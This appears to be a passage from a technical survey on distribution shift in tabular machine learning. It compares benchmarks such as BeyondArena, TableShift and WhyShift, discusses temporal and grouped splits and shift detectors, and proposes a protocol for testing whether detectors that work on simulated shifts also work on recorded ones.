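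A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a harmful shift. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole difference fell on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients would drop by 20 points. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen tolerance, separately for the two parts of the formula. If so, it looks for a few columns that could explain the loss. SHIFT needs outcomes from both hospitals, so it can diagnose a shift only after the labels arrive. A tester can also run it on a simulated split to check whether a small average gap hides a subgroup's loss that a monitor should catch.

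### Grouped and time-ordered tests

TableShift and WhyShift chose their main test cases partly because the shifts reduced accuracy. *Beyond IID*, which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark in June 2026, chose tasks by what the application requires. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, and a drop in accuracy was not among their criteria. Some tasks use random splits. Others use grouped splits, which keep all rows from a hospital or customer on one side, or temporal splits, in which every test row is later than the training rows.

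For a temporal task, the curators set the length of the test window by how far ahead the application has to predict, then move the window back through the data to get several tests. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients from each year from 2018 to 2025 and retrains its model annually. It can train on 2018–2024 and test on 2025, then train on 2018–2023 and test on 2024, and so on. BeyondArena rejects any split that leaves less than half the data for training, so the hospital would get four tests, the last on 2022.

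A split by date is the easiest recorded shift to test with. Many tables have dates, the outcomes are already known, and the tester does not pick a category that happens to be harmful. The date column should be removed, along with any steadily rising record number. *Beyond IID* credits an earlier benchmark, TabReD, with pointing out that tests of neural networks on tables had neglected time. It also cites TabReD's warning that random splits overestimate the performance of models that exploit leakage, meaning information from later rows that would not exist when the model makes its predictions.

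Random splits can also change which model appears best. On two grouped datasets, *Beyond IID* compared how models ranked under a grouped split and under a random one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. This means about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second. The paper calls the two datasets exemplary, so they may show a stronger effect than usual. The way the training data was split for tuning mattered less. Using random folds instead of grouped or temporal ones left the ranking unchanged, although the models did slightly worse on average.

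In the original results, tabular foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, while tuned trees and neural networks did best on large tables and on grouped and temporal splits. Table size explained most of the gap on temporal splits, since 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, foundation models were still at a disadvantage on grouped splits but not on temporal ones.

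Three months later, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its new model ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did better on grouped, temporal and large data, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and temporal tasks with tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs reported these results on its own model, and several of BeyondArena's creators work there.

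The result on grouped data also depends on whether models see the group identifier. BeyondArena removes this column where rows in a group can have different outcomes. Prior Labs put it back for its own models, and for a competitor that also benefited, after finding that the other models it tried gained nothing. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, this moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first and raised its Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins, from 1,240 to 1,288. A 48-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, so the top six are close together. Tests of detectors should leave the identifier out, as the NEO-Tab benchmark does.

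One result suggests that training on simulated shifts can help a model handle at least some recorded ones. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a foundation model only on synthetic tables in which the relations between columns change over time, then tested it on later periods in 18 datasets. Its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baselines. Eight of the datasets were themselves synthetic, so the average overstates the evidence from real data, but the researchers also report an advantage on the ten real datasets. Their simulation changes P(Y|X), whereas splitting on a feature's values and keeping that feature does not.

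### What carries over

The finding that carries over best is that most methods designed for robustness do not consistently beat ordinary models. In TableShift, none consistently beat gradient-boosted trees. Liu and colleagues found the same for most such methods on WhyShift, where tree ensembles did well in six of seven settings but lost about as much accuracy under shift as the other models. Helli and colleagues cite a similar result from a third benchmark, Wild-Tab, which covers three large regression tables, although trees had no advantage over neural networks on it.

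A method can lose less accuracy under shift and still be less accurate on the shifted data. On TableShift's food-stamp task, a method that protects the rarer outcome lost 1.9 points under shift, while CatBoost lost 2.4, but the first method's OOD accuracy was 75.2% and CatBoost's was 82.5%. Gardner and colleagues found that robust methods generally narrowed the gap by doing worse on ID data, not better on OOD data.

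Rankings of the other models carry over poorly. Liu and colleagues report that even with one training state and one outcome, the algorithms rank very differently from one target state to another. A team that picks the best model on one simulated split therefore has little reason to expect that model to rank first elsewhere.

None of this shows whether a detector that does best on simulated shifts will also do best on recorded ones. A model keeps its accuracy if the relation it learned still holds, while a detector succeeds if the new rows look different, and either can happen without the other. Two studies described earlier ran the same detectors on both kinds of shift, but neither was designed to test whether results on one carry over to the other.

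*When to Trust a PFN* split four of its datasets by the value of a feature (sex, admission type, education and elevation) and used recorded shifts in three (US states, a change of period at a bank, and two heart clinics). The table gives the average percentage of shifted batches that raised an alarm in each group.

| Detector | Four feature-value splits | Three recorded shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100 | 100 |
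| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 92 |
| K-S on predicted probabilities | 71 | 69 |
| Maximum softmax | 70 | 74 |
| CALD, TabPFN | 73 | 57 |
| CALD, TabICL | 56 | 76 |

Most rows look similar, but the order of the two versions of CALD reverses. The averages are also sensitive to individual tables. Without the Adult table, where CALD's one-sided test could not detect the shift, its feature-value figures rise to 97 for TabPFN and 75 for TabICL. The two groups contain different tables, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of shift from the effect of the data.

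Azizmalayeri and colleagues come closer, because they kept the training database fixed. They tested detectors on groups held out of one intensive-care database and on patients from another, which is a recorded difference between hospitals. With eICU and the ethnicity split, 18 of the 21 pairs among the seven detectors tabulated earlier ranked in the same order on the held-out group as on the other database. With MIMIC-IV and the first-ward split, 13 did, where random rankings would give 10 or 11 on average. The scores did not carry over. With MIMIC-IV, for example, the autoencoder scored 0.998 on the other database and 0.568 on the age split, although the different software behind the two databases may explain part of the higher score.

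A direct test would need both kinds of shift in the same table. Yu and colleagues recommend something similar for images, where most datasets cover only one kind of shift. Many tables already meet this requirement because they record a site, a date and personal characteristics. A tester could, for example, use records from two hospitals.

1. Train the detectors on the first hospital's patients up to 2023, and hold out some of those patients as ID test rows.
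2. Use the first hospital's 2024 patients and the second hospital's patients as recorded shifts.
3. Make simulated shifts of several strengths by biased sampling from the held-out patients.
4. Train a domain classifier on each shifted set to estimate its AUROC ceiling.
5. Compare the detectors' rankings on simulated and recorded sets with similar ceilings, and report the shift gap for each set.

Without the fourth step, a difference in shift strength would look like a failure to transfer. An AUROC of 0.60 on the 2024 patients, where the ceiling is 0.62, is a better result than 0.75 on a simulated split where the ceiling is 0.99.
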